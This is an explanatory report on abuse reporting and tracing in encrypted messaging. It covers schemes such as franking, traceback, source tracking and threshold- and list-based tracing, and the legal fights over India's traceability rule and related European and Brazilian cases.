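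Reporting a conversation usually means including the reporter's own messages. Older schemes didn't allow this because a reporter might invent them. In this scheme, the other side's app acknowledges each message when it arrives, and the platform stamps the acknowledgement. Tom can then prove what he asked even if the agent refuses to cooperate or goes offline. For a group of *n* people, the platform needs 2*n* counters. These take up very little space, but a large service would have to keep them synchronised across many servers. The researchers also describe a version in which the users' devices store the counters.

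### Who can still deny a message?

The oldest objection to franking is that it weakens the deniability that protects a journalist's source. If a hospital employee's chat with a journalist leaks, the platform can check whether a message is genuine, provided someone gives it the data stored on the journalist's phone.

Facebook replies that only the platform can do this. Outsiders can't check the reporting tag as long as the key stays secret, and Facebook changes the key periodically. But people who trust the platform may well accept its word as proof. Gregoire and colleagues acknowledge that under strong deniability only the moderator can verify a report, so nobody can catch a moderator who lies about the result. If the platform falsely named an employee, the employee would have no mathematical way to clear themselves.

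Pattison and Hopper (2023), in *Committee Moderation on Encrypted Messaging Platforms*, reduce this dependence on a single moderator by extending Hecate so that a group of moderators must agree before anyone learns or verifies who sent a message. Gregoire, Schell and Eskandarian let users choose among several approved moderators for the messages they send. Their design has to keep messages deniable to the platform and to the moderators the user didn't choose. Both approaches still require trust, but with a committee, one dishonest or frightened moderator can't expose someone alone.

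Critics also dispute whether franking is only a way to report abuse. *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2021) calls it "secure traceability cloaked in the veneer of abuse reporting". *Outside Looking In* (2022), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, argues instead that franking leaves end-to-end encryption intact, because one of the people in the conversation, who can already read the message, chooses to reveal it.

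The second view seems right about franking as Facebook built it. The platform learns the content of a message only from the recipient, and the stamp contains metadata that the platform already had. The criticism has more force when a service has promised to hide the sender. Eskandarian notes that some services conceal the sender even from the recipient. If they added franking, a recipient's report could reveal the sender to the moderator even though the recipient doesn't know who the sender is. He considers this unsuitable for general-purpose services. *Outside Looking In* warns that newer variants of franking could break the promise of encryption, and asks companies to state exactly what their version guarantees.

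Franking also works on any message, including lawful ones. A former partner could report an embarrassing but legal confession, and the moderator could verify it as easily as a threat. *Mild Asymmetric Message Franking* (2024) addresses this with a scheme that lets the moderator process only illegal messages. How well the scheme protects lawful speech depends on how the law, or whoever interprets it for the moderator, defines what is illegal.

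Finally, deniable franking can't make up for other weaknesses in a service. If two phones agree on their keys in a way that leaves proof of who took part, the sender loses deniability anyway.

### The person who has to report

A report also reveals information about the person who makes it. The moderator learns that Tom was talking to Maria's agent and may see Tom's own messages. *SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation schemes for encrypted services, calls it a major pitfall that reporting one abusive message can reveal the whole session. It describes schemes that let the victim disclose selected messages and keep the rest private.

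Moderators, by contrast, may need to see more of the conversation, because a single message can be hard to judge. Namavari and Ristenpart note that existing services send surrounding messages along with the one a user reports. They also cite research in which users wanted more say over which parts of a conversation moderators see. Transcript franking is a reasonable compromise, since the reporter chooses which messages to reveal and the moderator can see where others were left out. But if the reporter leaves out something embarrassing, the moderator may doubt the rest.

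Some services hide who talks to whom. Gregoire and colleagues want recipients on these services to be able to report a message without revealing that they received it. Onion franking allows this if the service can also carry reports anonymously. The message itself may still identify the reporter. Hiding Tom's account won't help much if the message contains his name or describes his camera.

Franking can also protect the person who reports a message. Someone who receives illegal material, such as images of child abuse, may fear that reporting it will make them a suspect. *Outside Looking In* points out that the stamp proves they received the material from another account.

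None of these schemes works until a recipient complains. Encrypted services depend on complaints more than other services do, because their software can't scan messages for abuse. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023) cites a survey in which 12% of adults and 15% of teenagers had experienced harassment on WhatsApp. Tom will probably complain, since he has lost a camera. Someone who is afraid of the sender may not, and someone who welcomed the message has no reason to. If they don't report it, the platform could find the message only by reading messages that nobody has reported, which franking was meant to avoid.

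Franking is now being extended to messaging services that connect to one another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is developing MIMI, a protocol that lets users of different messaging providers join the same group chats (Robert, 2026, *More Instant Messaging Interoperability (MIMI) using HTTPS and MLS*). *MIMI Hub-Retracted Messages* (IETF, 2026), a draft from July, uses MIMI's franking mechanism to confirm who sent a reported message. The provider that hosts the chat could then remove the sender. All these schemes were designed for human users.

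## Can a forwarded message be traced to its originator?

Franking shows which account sent Tom a message, but that account may only have passed it on. Suppose an agent on Maria's account falsely warns Ana, another seller, that the marketplace is closing and that sellers must move their money to a new account. Ana forwards the warning to Ben, Ben forwards it to Tom, and Tom loses €400. If Tom reports the message, franking identifies Ben's account, but Ben believed the warning too. To reach Maria's account, the originator, the marketplace would then need Ben to report Ana's message and Ana to report the agent's.

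### Walking back along the chain

*Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart, 2019) proposed a method that needs a report only from Tom. Every message, new or forwarded, gets its own tracing key, which only the sender's and recipient's apps hold. The sender's app uses this key to make two short strings for the platform to store. One is a label, F(k, m), computed from the tracing key k and the message m by the same kind of function that makes franking tags. The other is a pointer, which is the tracing key of the previous message in the chain, encrypted with the current key. A new message has no predecessor, so the app encrypts a random key instead, which makes new and forwarded messages look alike to the platform.

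Call the three tracing keys k1, k2 and k3, and the random key at the start k0. After the warning has reached Tom, the platform's table contains these rows:

| Delivery | Label | Pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's agent to Ana | F(k1, m) | k0, encrypted with k1 |
| Ana to Ben | F(k2, m) | k1, encrypted with k2 |
| Ben to Tom | F(k3, m) | k2, encrypted with k3 |

Without the keys, the platform can't tell that the rows concern the same message. The users have keys but not the pointers, so Tom can't tell whether Ben wrote the warning or forwarded it.

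When Tom reports the warning, his app sends the platform m and k3. The platform computes F(k3, m), finds the third row and decrypts its pointer to get k2. It uses k2 to find Ana's message to Ben and get k1, then uses k1 to find the agent's message to Ana and get k0. No row has the label F(k0, m), so the chain must have started with Maria's account. Everyone else's rows stay encrypted.

This is path traceback. Tree traceback adds pointers in the other direction, from each message to its forwards. If Ana had also sent the warning to her brother, the platform would find him too, along with anyone he forwarded it to. Path traceback is enough to ban the account that started a rumour, but a platform that wants to warn everyone who received it needs tree traceback. According to *SoK*, the platform would learn that Ana sent the warning to her brother but not that he forwarded it, but Tyagi and colleagues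 themselves say that tree traceback recovers the entire tree.

To frame someone, a dishonest user would need a different key and message that produce an existing label, which is as infeasible here as in franking. But *Impact Tracing*, by Wang, Xiang and colleagues, identifies a gap in the surrounding procedure, which is that the platform stores a row before the recipient's app has checked the message. If the app then rejects the message, the platform still has a record of something the recipient never accepted, which dishonest users could exploit to smear an honest user.

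The method is fast. The apps need less than 50 microseconds to make and check the strings, and the platform needs less than 100 microseconds to trace a message back one step. Storage is a bigger burden, because the platform has to keep a row for every message in case someone reports it. Tyagi and colleagues estimate about 2 terabytes a month for a service that carries a billion messages a day, and suggest keeping only the most recent rows.

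Privacy is a more serious problem. With franking, Tom reveals a conversation that he took part in, but with traceback his report also exposes Ana, who has never written to him. *Outside Looking In* accepts franking but objects to tracing because the platform learns something that neither Tom nor Ben chose to tell it. The objection applies to every scheme that traces further back than the last sender, though some expose far fewer people.

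### Naming only the originator

*Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging* (Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh, 2021) proposes source tracking, which identifies a message's originator but not the people who passed it on, such as Ana and Ben, who did nothing worse than believe a warning. The later Hecate scheme does the same.

In the simpler of the two designs, the originator's encrypted name travels with the message. When Maria's agent sends the warning, its app gives the platform a cryptographic commitment to the text. The platform encrypts the name of Maria's account with a key that only the platform has, then signs the encrypted name together with the commitment. Ana's app checks the signature and keeps it with the encrypted name and the commitment. When she forwards the warning, her app puts this package inside the end-to-end encrypted message, where the platform can't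 see it. Ben's app does the same when he forwards the warning. If Tom reports it, his app sends the package to the platform, which checks its own signature and decrypts the name.

The platform also must not be able to tell forwards from new messages. Each forward therefore carries its own commitment to an empty message, which the platform signs just as it would sign one for a new message.

Because the users' apps carry the packages, the platform stores nothing per message. Peale and colleagues estimate that traceback would need terabytes of extra storage a day on a service as large as WhatsApp. Their simpler design finds an originator in under 60 microseconds, however long the forwarding chain is, and adds about 20 microseconds of server computation per delivery.

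Peale and colleagues' first design leaks one piece of information. The package stays the same each time a message is forwarded, so someone who receives the same text twice can tell whether both copies came from the same original message. They give the example of an insider at the messaging company who sends one text separately to several people. If somebody later reports the text, the insider can work out which recipient's copy it came from. Their second design prevents this by re-randomising the package at every forward, which takes milliseconds instead of microseconds.

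Both designs keep messages deniable to outsiders, but Peale and colleagues warn that the platform could misuse its ability to attach extra information to a package, such as the time of sending. If it gave every message a unique number and published hashes of the genuine ones, anyone could check whether a leaked message was real.

Both source tracking and the 2019 traceback system assume that the platform knows who is writing to whom. *Anonymous Traceback for End-to-End Encryption* (Kenney, Tang and Wu, 2022) notes that most traceback systems don't work on services that offer anonymity, and presents one that is meant to.

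Source tracking protects people who forward a message, but not its originator. Peale and colleagues give the example of a journalist who reports a piece of misinformation. Traceback would expose the contact who forwarded it to the journalist, and source tracking would not. But if the message is a leaked document, source tracking would identify the originator, who may be the person most at risk.

### Looking for influential spreaders

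False stories often do most of their damage through forwarding. The originator may have told three people, one of whom passed the story to several large groups. Impact tracing, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to identify the accounts that did most to spread a message and hide the rest.

Wang and colleagues estimate an account's influence using a standard measure of how deep it lies in the network. The measure removes the accounts with the fewest connections, layer by layer, and treats those that remain longest as the most influential. Counting forwards is not enough, because someone who sends a message to 50 people at the edge of a network may have little effect if none of them passes it on.

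If the platform could see the exact forwarding network, it would also see everyone with little influence. A second organisation therefore runs a "tag server", which stores a short tag for each message. During a trace, the platform asks this server, for one connection after another, whether the warning passed from one account to the other. The server always answers yes if the warning did pass. Otherwise it usually answers no, but with a fixed probability it answers yes. The platform gets a network that contains all the real forwards and many false ones.

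The platform then estimates which apparent forwards are real. In one worked example, the false-yes rate is 10%, and an account with 100 contacts appears to have forwarded the message to three of them. Chance alone would produce about ten false yeses, so each apparent forward has a 90% probability of being false. For an account with ten contacts and one apparent forward, that probability is 42%. The platform refines these estimates using the fact that an account must receive a message before passing it on.

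In simulations on real social networks, the accounts this method identified matched those in the exact network 82% to 99% of the time, depending on how much noise the server added. The method stores six bytes per message and delays delivery by less than a quarter of a millisecond.

That may be good enough to decide whose forwards to slow down, but it is weak evidence for blaming anyone. At the noisier settings, the platform could identify people who never received or sent the message. Even a correct result doesn't establish intent, since Ana might be an influential spreader because many people trust her. The scheme also fails to protect the others if the platform and the tag server collude.

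### Waiting for enough reports

None of these methods checks whether a message deserves tracing. Liu, Roche and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging*, point out that a government agent who receives a leak could expose the leaker with a single complaint. They propose that the platform learn nothing until many recipients have complained. They reason that viral falsehoods reach many people, while leaks usually reach few.

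The number of complaints has to stay secret, or the platform could watch them build up against a particular message. FACTS hides the count in a large shared table of zeros and ones. Each message corresponds to a scattered set of positions, which recipients can work out but the platform can't. Each user may change only a small set of positions. To complain, Tom's app looks for a zero in a position that belongs to both sets and changes it to a one. If it finds none, it changes another position in Tom's set, so that every complaint looks the same to the platform. Once enough of the message's positions contain ones, the next app to complain reveals the message and its originator.

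Different messages share positions in the table, so the count is approximate. The error is below 3% in most realistic conditions, and the table takes up only 12 megabytes. But the method works best for thresholds in the hundreds or higher. The platform can also see who complains and when, so if Ben writes to Tom and Tom complains a moment later, it can guess which message he means.

*Anonymous Complaint Aggregation for Secure Messaging* (Bell and Eskandarian, 2024) describes a way to count complaints about a message exactly. It uses two servers, one run by the platform and one by an outside moderator. The platform's server can identify who complained but not which message they complained about. It shuffles the complaints and passes them to the moderator's server, which can count complaints about the same message but can't identify who made them. A second complaint from the same user about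 the same message produces a repeated tag, so the server discards it. When the count reaches the threshold, the moderator's server has to prove this to the platform before tracing starts.

If the two servers collude, they can identify an originator after one complaint. Both systems are also vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which someone defeats a rule that counts accounts by creating many false ones. A person with 100 accounts can file 100 complaints. Bell and Eskandarian say that their scheme doesn't prevent this and that the service must screen out false accounts by other means. Screening is likely to get harder as AI agents make it cheaper to run many accounts.

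A message can also reach the threshold because it is unpopular rather than harmful. Bell and Eskandarian mention a widely forwarded notice with the time and place of a protest. If 10,000 people receive it, a threshold of 100 complaints is met when 1% of them complain because they oppose the protest.

*How to Trace Viral Content in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Branco, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that counts forwards instead of complaints, so that the platform can trace only messages that have travelled along a long chain. These would still include a popular protest notice. The paper proves that with a sharp cut-off, such as making a message traceable at 100 forwards but keeping its originator fully anonymous at 99, the attached data would have to grow with the length of the chain. The data can stay small if the gap between the two limits is wider, but the construction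 needs strong cryptographic assumptions.

### Tracing only what is on a list

Another approach allows tracing only for certain content. *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content* (Bartusek, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which the platform can identify a message's originator only if the message is on a list fixed in advance, such as a database of known child sexual abuse images. For any other message, the originator's name stays encrypted, even if a recipient hands everything to the platform.

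A simplified version with one forbidden message, x, shows how this is possible. The platform chooses a secret number *a* and publishes two values, A = g^a and B = H(x)^a. Here g is a public constant and H is a function that turns a message into a number. The arithmetic takes place in a system where nobody can work out *a* from A. To send a message y, the app picks two random numbers, *b* and *c*, and computes

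Q = g^b · H(y)^c

S = A^b · B^c

The app encrypts the sender's name with S, which equals g^(ab) · H(x)^(ac), and attaches Q. The platform can raise Q to the power *a* to get g^(ab) · H(y)^(ac). If y is the forbidden message x, this result equals S and the platform can decrypt the name. Otherwise, S looks like a random number to the platform. The sender's app never learns x.

Signing and checking a message takes tens of milliseconds with a real list. The scheme adds less than 1% to the data sent for a typical 400-kilobyte picture and about 15% to its delivery time.

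All of this depends on what is on the list. An outside body, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, would approve it, and users' apps could check that approval without seeing the contents. Bartusek and colleagues acknowledge that this moves trust from the platform to the list keeper. A dishonest keeper could add a protest leaflet, and outsiders couldn't inspect the list to find it, because the rest of the material is illegal to look at. As a safeguard, several bodies could keep lists, and the system could trace only what appears on all of them. *SoK* describes other safeguards, such as having the platform prove that a particular item is not on the list, or letting users learn after a delay that the system revealed their content. Such safeguards are rare. Of 82 moderation designs that require users to trust something held by the server, only about half mention transparency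 at all.

An image also has to be on the list before anyone sends it, so the system can't trace the originator of one that the keeper adds a week later. Bartusek and colleagues consider the system unsuitable for misinformation, since new falsehoods appear constantly and it is unclear who has the authority to define them. The false warning that Tom received would not have been on any list.

Bartusek and colleagues also give up deniability, which Peale and colleagues had kept, because a platform that can forge messages can frame its users. They judged that a false accusation of sharing child abuse images would be so damaging that even the platform should be unable to forge the evidence. A real match can then also convince the police. Giving up deniability seems right for serious crimes, though a whistleblower would probably prefer to keep it.

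### Four parties and three conditions

At the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Wang, Xiang and colleagues, in *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems*, presented a scheme that requires many reports, a match on a list and an independent review before any trace. Most of them had also worked on impact tracing. The scheme divides the work among four parties:

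- *Recipients* report messages they object to.
- *The platform* delivers messages, collects the reports and performs the last step of a trace.
- *The regulator* keeps a private list of forbidden content and checks reported messages against it.
- *The moderator* reads the messages that the regulator has matched and decides whether each one really is harmful.

The regulator's role resembles that of the US child-protection centre. The moderator's resembles that of the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Meta.

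When Maria's agent sends a message, its app attaches an encrypted form of the account's identity, *u*. The app picks a random number *r* and computes

g^r and (R · M · P)^r · u

where R, M and P are the public keys of the regulator, the moderator and the platform. Each of them can use its secret key to remove its own factor, and *u* appears only when all three have done so. The app also attaches a token showing that the sender is a registered user, and a proof that the encrypted identity belongs to whoever holds the token. Tom's app checks these and rejects a message if they are wrong. Forwards carry the original attachments unchanged.

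Tom's app encrypts the message and its attachments so that the regulator can open them only if the message is on the regulator's list. It then locks the result with another key and sends the platform one share of that key. If the threshold is 20 reports, any 20 different shares reconstruct the key, while 19 reveal nothing about it. A tag shows whether somebody has reported the same message twice, but doesn't identify the person.

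Once the platform has 20 shares, it removes the outer lock and passes the package to the regulator. If the message isn't on the list, the regulator can't read it and the process stops. If the message is on the list, the regulator removes its factor from the identity, proves that it did so correctly, and sends the case to the moderator. The moderator reads the message and either stops the trace or removes the second factor. The platform can remove the last factor, and learn that the message came from Maria's account, only after the moderator has removed the second. The platform doesn't learn who reported the message.

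The scheme checks the list when someone reports a message, so the regulator can add content that is already spreading. Bartusek and colleagues' system instead uses the list as it stood when the message was sent. The scheme's moderator sees only messages that have passed the other two tests, which keeps the list private and gives the moderator less to read. Liu and colleagues had doubted that people could review every complaint by hand.

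Wang and colleagues claim that nobody can abuse the system as long as one of the four parties is honest, even if the other three collude. An honest regulator keeps innocent messages off the list, an honest moderator refuses to pass them on, and an honest platform won't complete the trace. If all three organisations are dishonest, honest recipients can still stop them by supplying too few shares.

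The last case is weaker than it sounds, because the proof counts all recipients as one party. Every recipient has a copy of the originator's encrypted identity, so if the platform, regulator and moderator work together, they need only one recipient's copy to identify the originator. The proof also can't establish that the three organisations are independent, and a single government might be able to pressure them all. The mathematics can't ensure that a moderator reads carefully or judges fairly, and the scheme allows an automated classifier to do the judging.

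Wang and colleagues argue that a tracing system can't be safe if none of its parties are honest. For tracing to work, the other parties must be able to identify the originator without the originator's help, because the originator could refuse to give it. If those parties can do this together for a harmful message, they can also agree to do it for a harmless one. The argument is convincing, and it applies to any tracing system, however good its cryptography.

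The scheme adds about 1.25 milliseconds of computation to a one-kilobyte message, compared with about 0.2 milliseconds for source tracking or Hecate and 13.5 for Bartusek and colleagues' scheme. When Wang and colleagues built it into Signal's software, the average delivery time rose from 77.9 to 80.4 milliseconds. The scheme adds 614 bytes to each message, and each report is 1,708 bytes. Combining the reports takes 5.9 milliseconds at a threshold of 20 and 53.1 at a threshold of 60. The three organisations then need less than a millisecond each, not counting the time spent judging the message.

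The list is more of a burden, because every user's device must store it and download the additions. With 10 million entries, it takes up 320 megabytes on each device, though the regulator can encode it in under five minutes. Wang and colleagues also say that using the technology responsibly would require clear laws and independent oversight.

| Scheme | What a trace reveals | Who learns it | Who must be trusted |
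|---|---|---|---|
| Path traceback | Every account from the originator to the reporter | Platform | Platform, and every recipient |
| Tree traceback | Everyone who sent or received the message | Platform | Platform, and every recipient |
| Source tracking | Originator | Platform | Platform, and every recipient |
| Impact tracing | Probable influential spreaders, within a noisy network | Platform | Platform and tag server not to collude |
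| FACTS | Originator, after roughly a set number of complaints | Platform | Platform and recipients not to collude |
| Exact threshold | Originator, after exactly a set number of complaints | Platform | The two servers not to collude, and whoever screens out false accounts |
| List-based tracing | Originator of listed content | Platform | List keeper |
| Minimal-trust scheme | Originator, if the message meets all three conditions | Platform; the regulator and moderator see only the message | Any one of the platform, the regulator, the moderator or the recipients as a group |

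The safest schemes in the table also trace the fewest messages. The false warning reached Tom through two forwards, and path traceback or source tracking would have led to Maria's account. If nobody else complained, the minimal-trust scheme would have revealed nothing, because the warning was not on a list and would have had too few reports.

### Where the chain begins

All these schemes depend on the app's forwarding function. If someone copies the content into a new message instead, a new chain starts, and a trace ends at the account that made the copy. Wang and colleagues regard this as an inherent limit of tracing. Peale and colleagues accordingly define the result of a trace as the first account to send the forwarded message. That account may not belong to the message's real author.

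The platform can therefore name an innocent person as the originator. If Ana had typed out the warning for her friends instead of forwarding it, the platform would have named her, and its records would have looked the same as if she had invented the story. The same could happen to the owner of an honest AI agent that summarises incoming messages and sends the summaries on.

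## Why have legal demands for traceability been resisted?

In 2021 India made this kind of tracing a legal requirement. The cryptographer Matthew Green recounts on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that misinformation spread by message had led to mob attacks, and the authorities wanted to find the accounts that first sent it. WhatsApp sued within months. More than five years later, the courts still haven't decided whether the rule is lawful.

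### India's rule 4(2)

Rule 4(2) of India's Information Technology Rules applies to large services that are mainly for messaging. According to Money9, such a service must help identify the first sender of a piece of information when a court orders it to. A government authority can also give the order, without a judge, under the interception section of India's Information Technology Act.

The text of the rule sets some limits. An order must concern a listed type of offence, such as one against national security or public order, or one involving rape or child sexual abuse material. The authorities can't issue one if a less intrusive method would work. The service doesn't have to disclose the contents of any message or anything about its other users.

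The government relied on these limits in defending the rule. Tech Observer (2021) quotes a ministry statement that tracing was meant for "very serious offenses" and reports the IT minister's assurance that WhatsApp would keep working normally.

WhatsApp wants the Delhi High Court to declare the rule unconstitutional and beyond the government's powers under the Act. It also wants protection from criminal liability if it doesn't comply, according to Oneindia's *Delhi HC asks Centre to respond to pleas by FB, WhatsApp*. Supreme Today (2024) reports that WhatsApp mainly argues that complying would require it to break end-to-end encryption, which would infringe the privacy and free speech of hundreds of millions of people.

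At a hearing in April 2024, WhatsApp's lawyer, Tejas Karia, complained that the government had consulted nobody and warned that "if we are told to break encryption, then WhatsApp goes." Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024) reports that when the judges asked whether any other country had such a rule, they were told, "Not even in Brazil." According to Editorji (2024), the judges recognised the importance of privacy but wanted to balance it against other concerns, such as communal violence.

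The case has moved slowly since. The Supreme Court had just sent related petitions from other high courts to the Delhi High Court, and by January 2026 WhatsApp's petition was one of a batch of 24. On 8 January, in an order filed under *Foundation for Independent Journalism v. Union of India* (2021), the Delhi High Court moved the batch to a bench without Justice Tejas Karia, who had argued WhatsApp's side before he became a judge. The challenge was still pending in August, according to Naregal's *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (2026), and WhatsApp was still fighting the rule on 2 December, according to Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (2026).

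Meanwhile, the Indian government is trying to tie accounts more closely to people. It has given WhatsApp until 31 December 2026 to make the app stop working when someone removes the phone's SIM card. WhatsApp, which has more than 500 million users in India, offered to do this only for high-risk users, but the government refused (Kanchwala, 2026, *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rule, Faces December 31 Deadline From Government*). The IT ministry also opposes WhatsApp's planned usernames because it thinks they would help impersonators and hinder investigations (Gupta, 2026, *MeitY plans common rules for messaging apps as it opposes WhatsApp usernames*). Experts quoted in Bhattacharya's *India's tussle with WhatsApp over usernames could set a bad precedent* (2026) fear that other governments will make similar demands if WhatsApp gives in.

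Much of this pressure comes from "digital arrest" scams, in which fraudsters pose as police officers and frighten people into paying. In November the Supreme Court told WhatsApp and similar services to report what they plan to do about the scams, according to *Supreme Court Directs WhatsApp And Other Intermediaries To Inform Measures* (Anjum, 2026). SIM binding wouldn't show who started a rumour, but it could help the police identify an account's owner, which they would still have to do after tracing the rumour to an account.

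### A label or a hash?

Rule 4(2) doesn't specify how services should find an originator. Experts debated one design that would label every new message. V. Kamakoti of the technology institute IIT Madras proposed that the sender's app attach a "watermark" containing the sender's account ID, which would stay on the message as people forwarded it. Green suggests that the service could encrypt the label with its own key, so that the police would need the service's help to read it. Source tracking works similarly, with much stronger protection against forgery.

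The label would identify Maria's account without exposing Ana and Ben, which Green sees as an advantage over the 2019 traceback system. But it works only if the sender's app attaches the correct label. Some people argued that a label was only a small change, since WhatsApp already collects metadata. The security researcher Anand Venkatanarayanan replied in MediaNama (2021) that end-to-end encryption and traceability are incompatible.

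In the other design, the service stores a hash of each message, a short string computed from its content, with the sender and the time. The police submit the text of a rumour, and the service hashes it and looks for the earliest match, without decrypting any messages.

However, the same text always produces the same hash. Anyone with access to the table could take a protest slogan, compute its hash and get a list of everybody who had sent it. Short messages, such as "Yes", would be easy to guess. An ordinary hash also changes completely if someone alters a single character. Green notes that "perceptual" hashes for pictures and videos survive small edits, but the service would still need access to the hashes of what people send.

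Franking avoids the guessing problem because the app mixes a new random number into each tag. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer, argues in *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* that franking could therefore be a basis for tracing. The police would submit the text they were looking for, Facebook would check it against the franking tags, and the earliest matching tag would identify the originator. Kobeissi argues that this wouldn't violate confidentiality the way ordinary interception does, because the police already know the text.

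Each copy of the rumour has its own random number, which only the people in that conversation can see, so a report from Tom lets Facebook check only Tom's copy. Kobeissi mentions "minor changes" to the app but doesn't say how these would get the missing numbers from people who haven't complained. Without those numbers, Facebook couldn't sort all the copies by date. In his simplest version, Facebook would also share its secret key with the Indian government. Anyone with that key can create valid stamps as well as check them, so the government could fabricate evidence against any user.

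Kobeissi had a stronger case when he challenged WhatsApp's claim that experts agreed that tracing breaks encryption. The sources WhatsApp cited were legal and social non-profits, such as Access Now and the Internet Society, and he knew of no open technical discussion that could have produced a consensus. Green also thinks "impossible" is too strong a word. The schemes researchers have published since then support both of them on this point.

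Green and Kobeissi disagree about what encryption is supposed to protect. Green distinguishes the content of a message from the fact that a particular person sent it. If he forwards a meme that mocks the King of Sweden, the meme is no secret, but he may badly want to hide that he sent it. This differs from hiding metadata. WhatsApp may know that he texted 500 people last month, but it shouldn't know that any of those texts made fun of the king. Kobeissi's argument that the police already know the text doesn't answer this, because the police are trying to learn who sent it.

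### Recording every message to trace a few

The police can already trace a message without breaking encryption, by asking each person in turn who sent it to them. But this fails if someone refuses, has deleted the message or has lost their phone. Green points out that a compulsory system must therefore collect tracing information from everyone whenever they send a message, before anybody knows which messages will matter. He considers this "pretty much synonymous with mass surveillance".

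A European case tested a similar argument, though it concerned decryption rather than tracing. In 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide the information needed to decrypt six suspects' messages. The six had used Telegram's end-to-end encrypted "secret chats", and the company refused, saying it couldn't open these without weakening encryption for all its users. One Russian court fined Telegram, and another ordered the app blocked. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, then challenged the law behind the order in the case that became the European Court of Human Rights' *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024).

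That law required messaging services to store the contents of all communications for six months and the metadata for a year. They also had to give the security services direct remote access and help them decrypt messages. Russia replied that the FSB had asked about only six phone numbers, with a court's approval, and that terrorists had used secret chats to coordinate an attack in St Petersburg.

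The court accepted that fighting terrorism was a legitimate aim but found that the law violated the right to respect for private life and correspondence. Storing people's messages interfered with that right even if no official ever read them, and the law applied to everyone, including people under no suspicion. The judges were also concerned that the security services could reach the data without showing the company a court's authorisation. They found the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages disproportionate because it risked forcing companies to weaken encryption for all users.

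The court reached the last finding partly because Russia offered nothing to refute Podchasov's argument that the FSB's demand would affect every user. A government with a working scheme that opened only selected messages might defend its demand more successfully. The judgment mentions traceability only when quoting a United Nations report, which warns that tracing requirements "could" weaken encryption.

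The judgment became final in May 2024. It has had little influence over Russia, which had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. The European Audiovisual Observatory calls it "highly relevant" for all the countries still in the Convention. It doesn't bind India, which was never a party, but the Delhi judges may find its reasoning persuasive.

Source tracking partly answers the objection because it needs no central store. That makes it very different from Russia's six months of stored messages and much less intrusive than a table of hashes. But every message still carries an encrypted label containing a name, which the service can decrypt once a recipient hands the message over. The objection is therefore strongest against a stored hash and weakest against an encrypted label.

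### Chilled speech, wrong names and political targets

People may say less if they think the authorities could trace their words, even if nobody ever does. In *Podchasov*, the European Information Society Institute, which the court allowed to comment on the case, warned that this would make journalists and opposition activists hesitate to speak up or contact their sources.

A traceability rule about serious offences could plausibly still deter someone from forwarding a joke about a minister, because that person has to guess how officials will interpret the rule in future. This effect is very hard to measure, since messages that people decide not to send leave no record. India argues that ordinary users have nothing to fear from such a rule, and the European court accepts that privacy must sometimes give way to the prevention of crime.

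Tracing can also implicate someone who merely reposted a message. This may be common because, as Green notes, many people save a file and upload it again instead of pressing "forward". He is more worried about schemes that reveal the whole forwarding path, which he calls "a recipe for persecuting innocent people". Source tracking doesn't reveal that path, and India's rule doesn't require services to do so.

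The rule creates another version of this problem. If a message started abroad, its originator under the rule is the first person in India to send it. Suppose Maria's agent sent the false warning from Portugal, and Ana was the first person in India to forward it. Ana would legally be the originator, even if a perfect tracing system showed that she wasn't. A government can fairly reply that a trace is only a starting point for police questions, provided the police treat it that way, but Ana would still have to explain herself to them.

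Opponents also fear that governments will use tracing against their critics. India's rule allows tracing on grounds that include public order and friendly relations with foreign states, which could cover much political speech. The government itself can also issue an order. The rule requires less intrusive methods to be tried first, but this safeguard depends on officials restraining themselves or on courts checking them afterwards.

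Green directs part of this criticism at his fellow researchers, asking them not to build surveillance systems while leaving "preventing abuse" to later papers. He argues that giving the authorities access is relatively easy, and that the hard scientific problem is preventing the wrong kind of access. Some later designs try to prevent abuse by requiring many complaints, a match on a list or the agreement of several organisations. Rule 4(2) requires none of these safeguards, so a service could comply with a much cruder system.

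### Would it catch serious offenders?

Green doubts that tracing would catch any criminal who takes steps to avoid it. Europol and the EU's cybersecurity agency made a similar point about weakened encryption in a 2016 joint statement, which the *Podchasov* judgment quotes. If they are right, tracing would mostly expose people who had no reason to hide and miss the most dangerous offenders.

But many offenders are careless. Someone who starts a rumour in anger may not think about the police, and even planned crimes can involve popular apps, as Russia's example of the St Petersburg attack suggests. Tracing could therefore help against mob violence while doing little against organised crime, which is a narrower benefit than the national security language in India's rule implies.

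Critics also say that the police have other options. The UN report lists better-funded traditional policing, undercover operations, analysis of metadata and cooperation between countries. The European Information Society Institute suggested searching the devices of particular suspects. It saw an advantage in the cost and effort of such methods, which force the police to choose their targets. The police may reply that these methods are little help when a rumour is spreading through a town and they don't yet have a suspect. Analysing metadata also intrudes on privacy.

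### Brazil's shelved bill

Brazil tried to limit tracing to messages that spread widely. The version of its "Fake News Bill" that the Senate passed in 2020 would have made messaging services keep records of mass forwarding for three months. It defined mass forwarding as more than five users sending the same message to groups or lists within 15 days. The records would have shown who forwarded the message and when, but not its content. Only a court could have ordered access to them. Services would have had to destroy the records of messages that reached fewer than 1,000 people.

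The bill's threshold of 1,000 people would have protected most private conversations from a later trace. But a service can't know in advance which messages will reach that many people, so it would have had to record many more forwards than it kept. The bill also targeted people who forwarded a message, including those who believed it.

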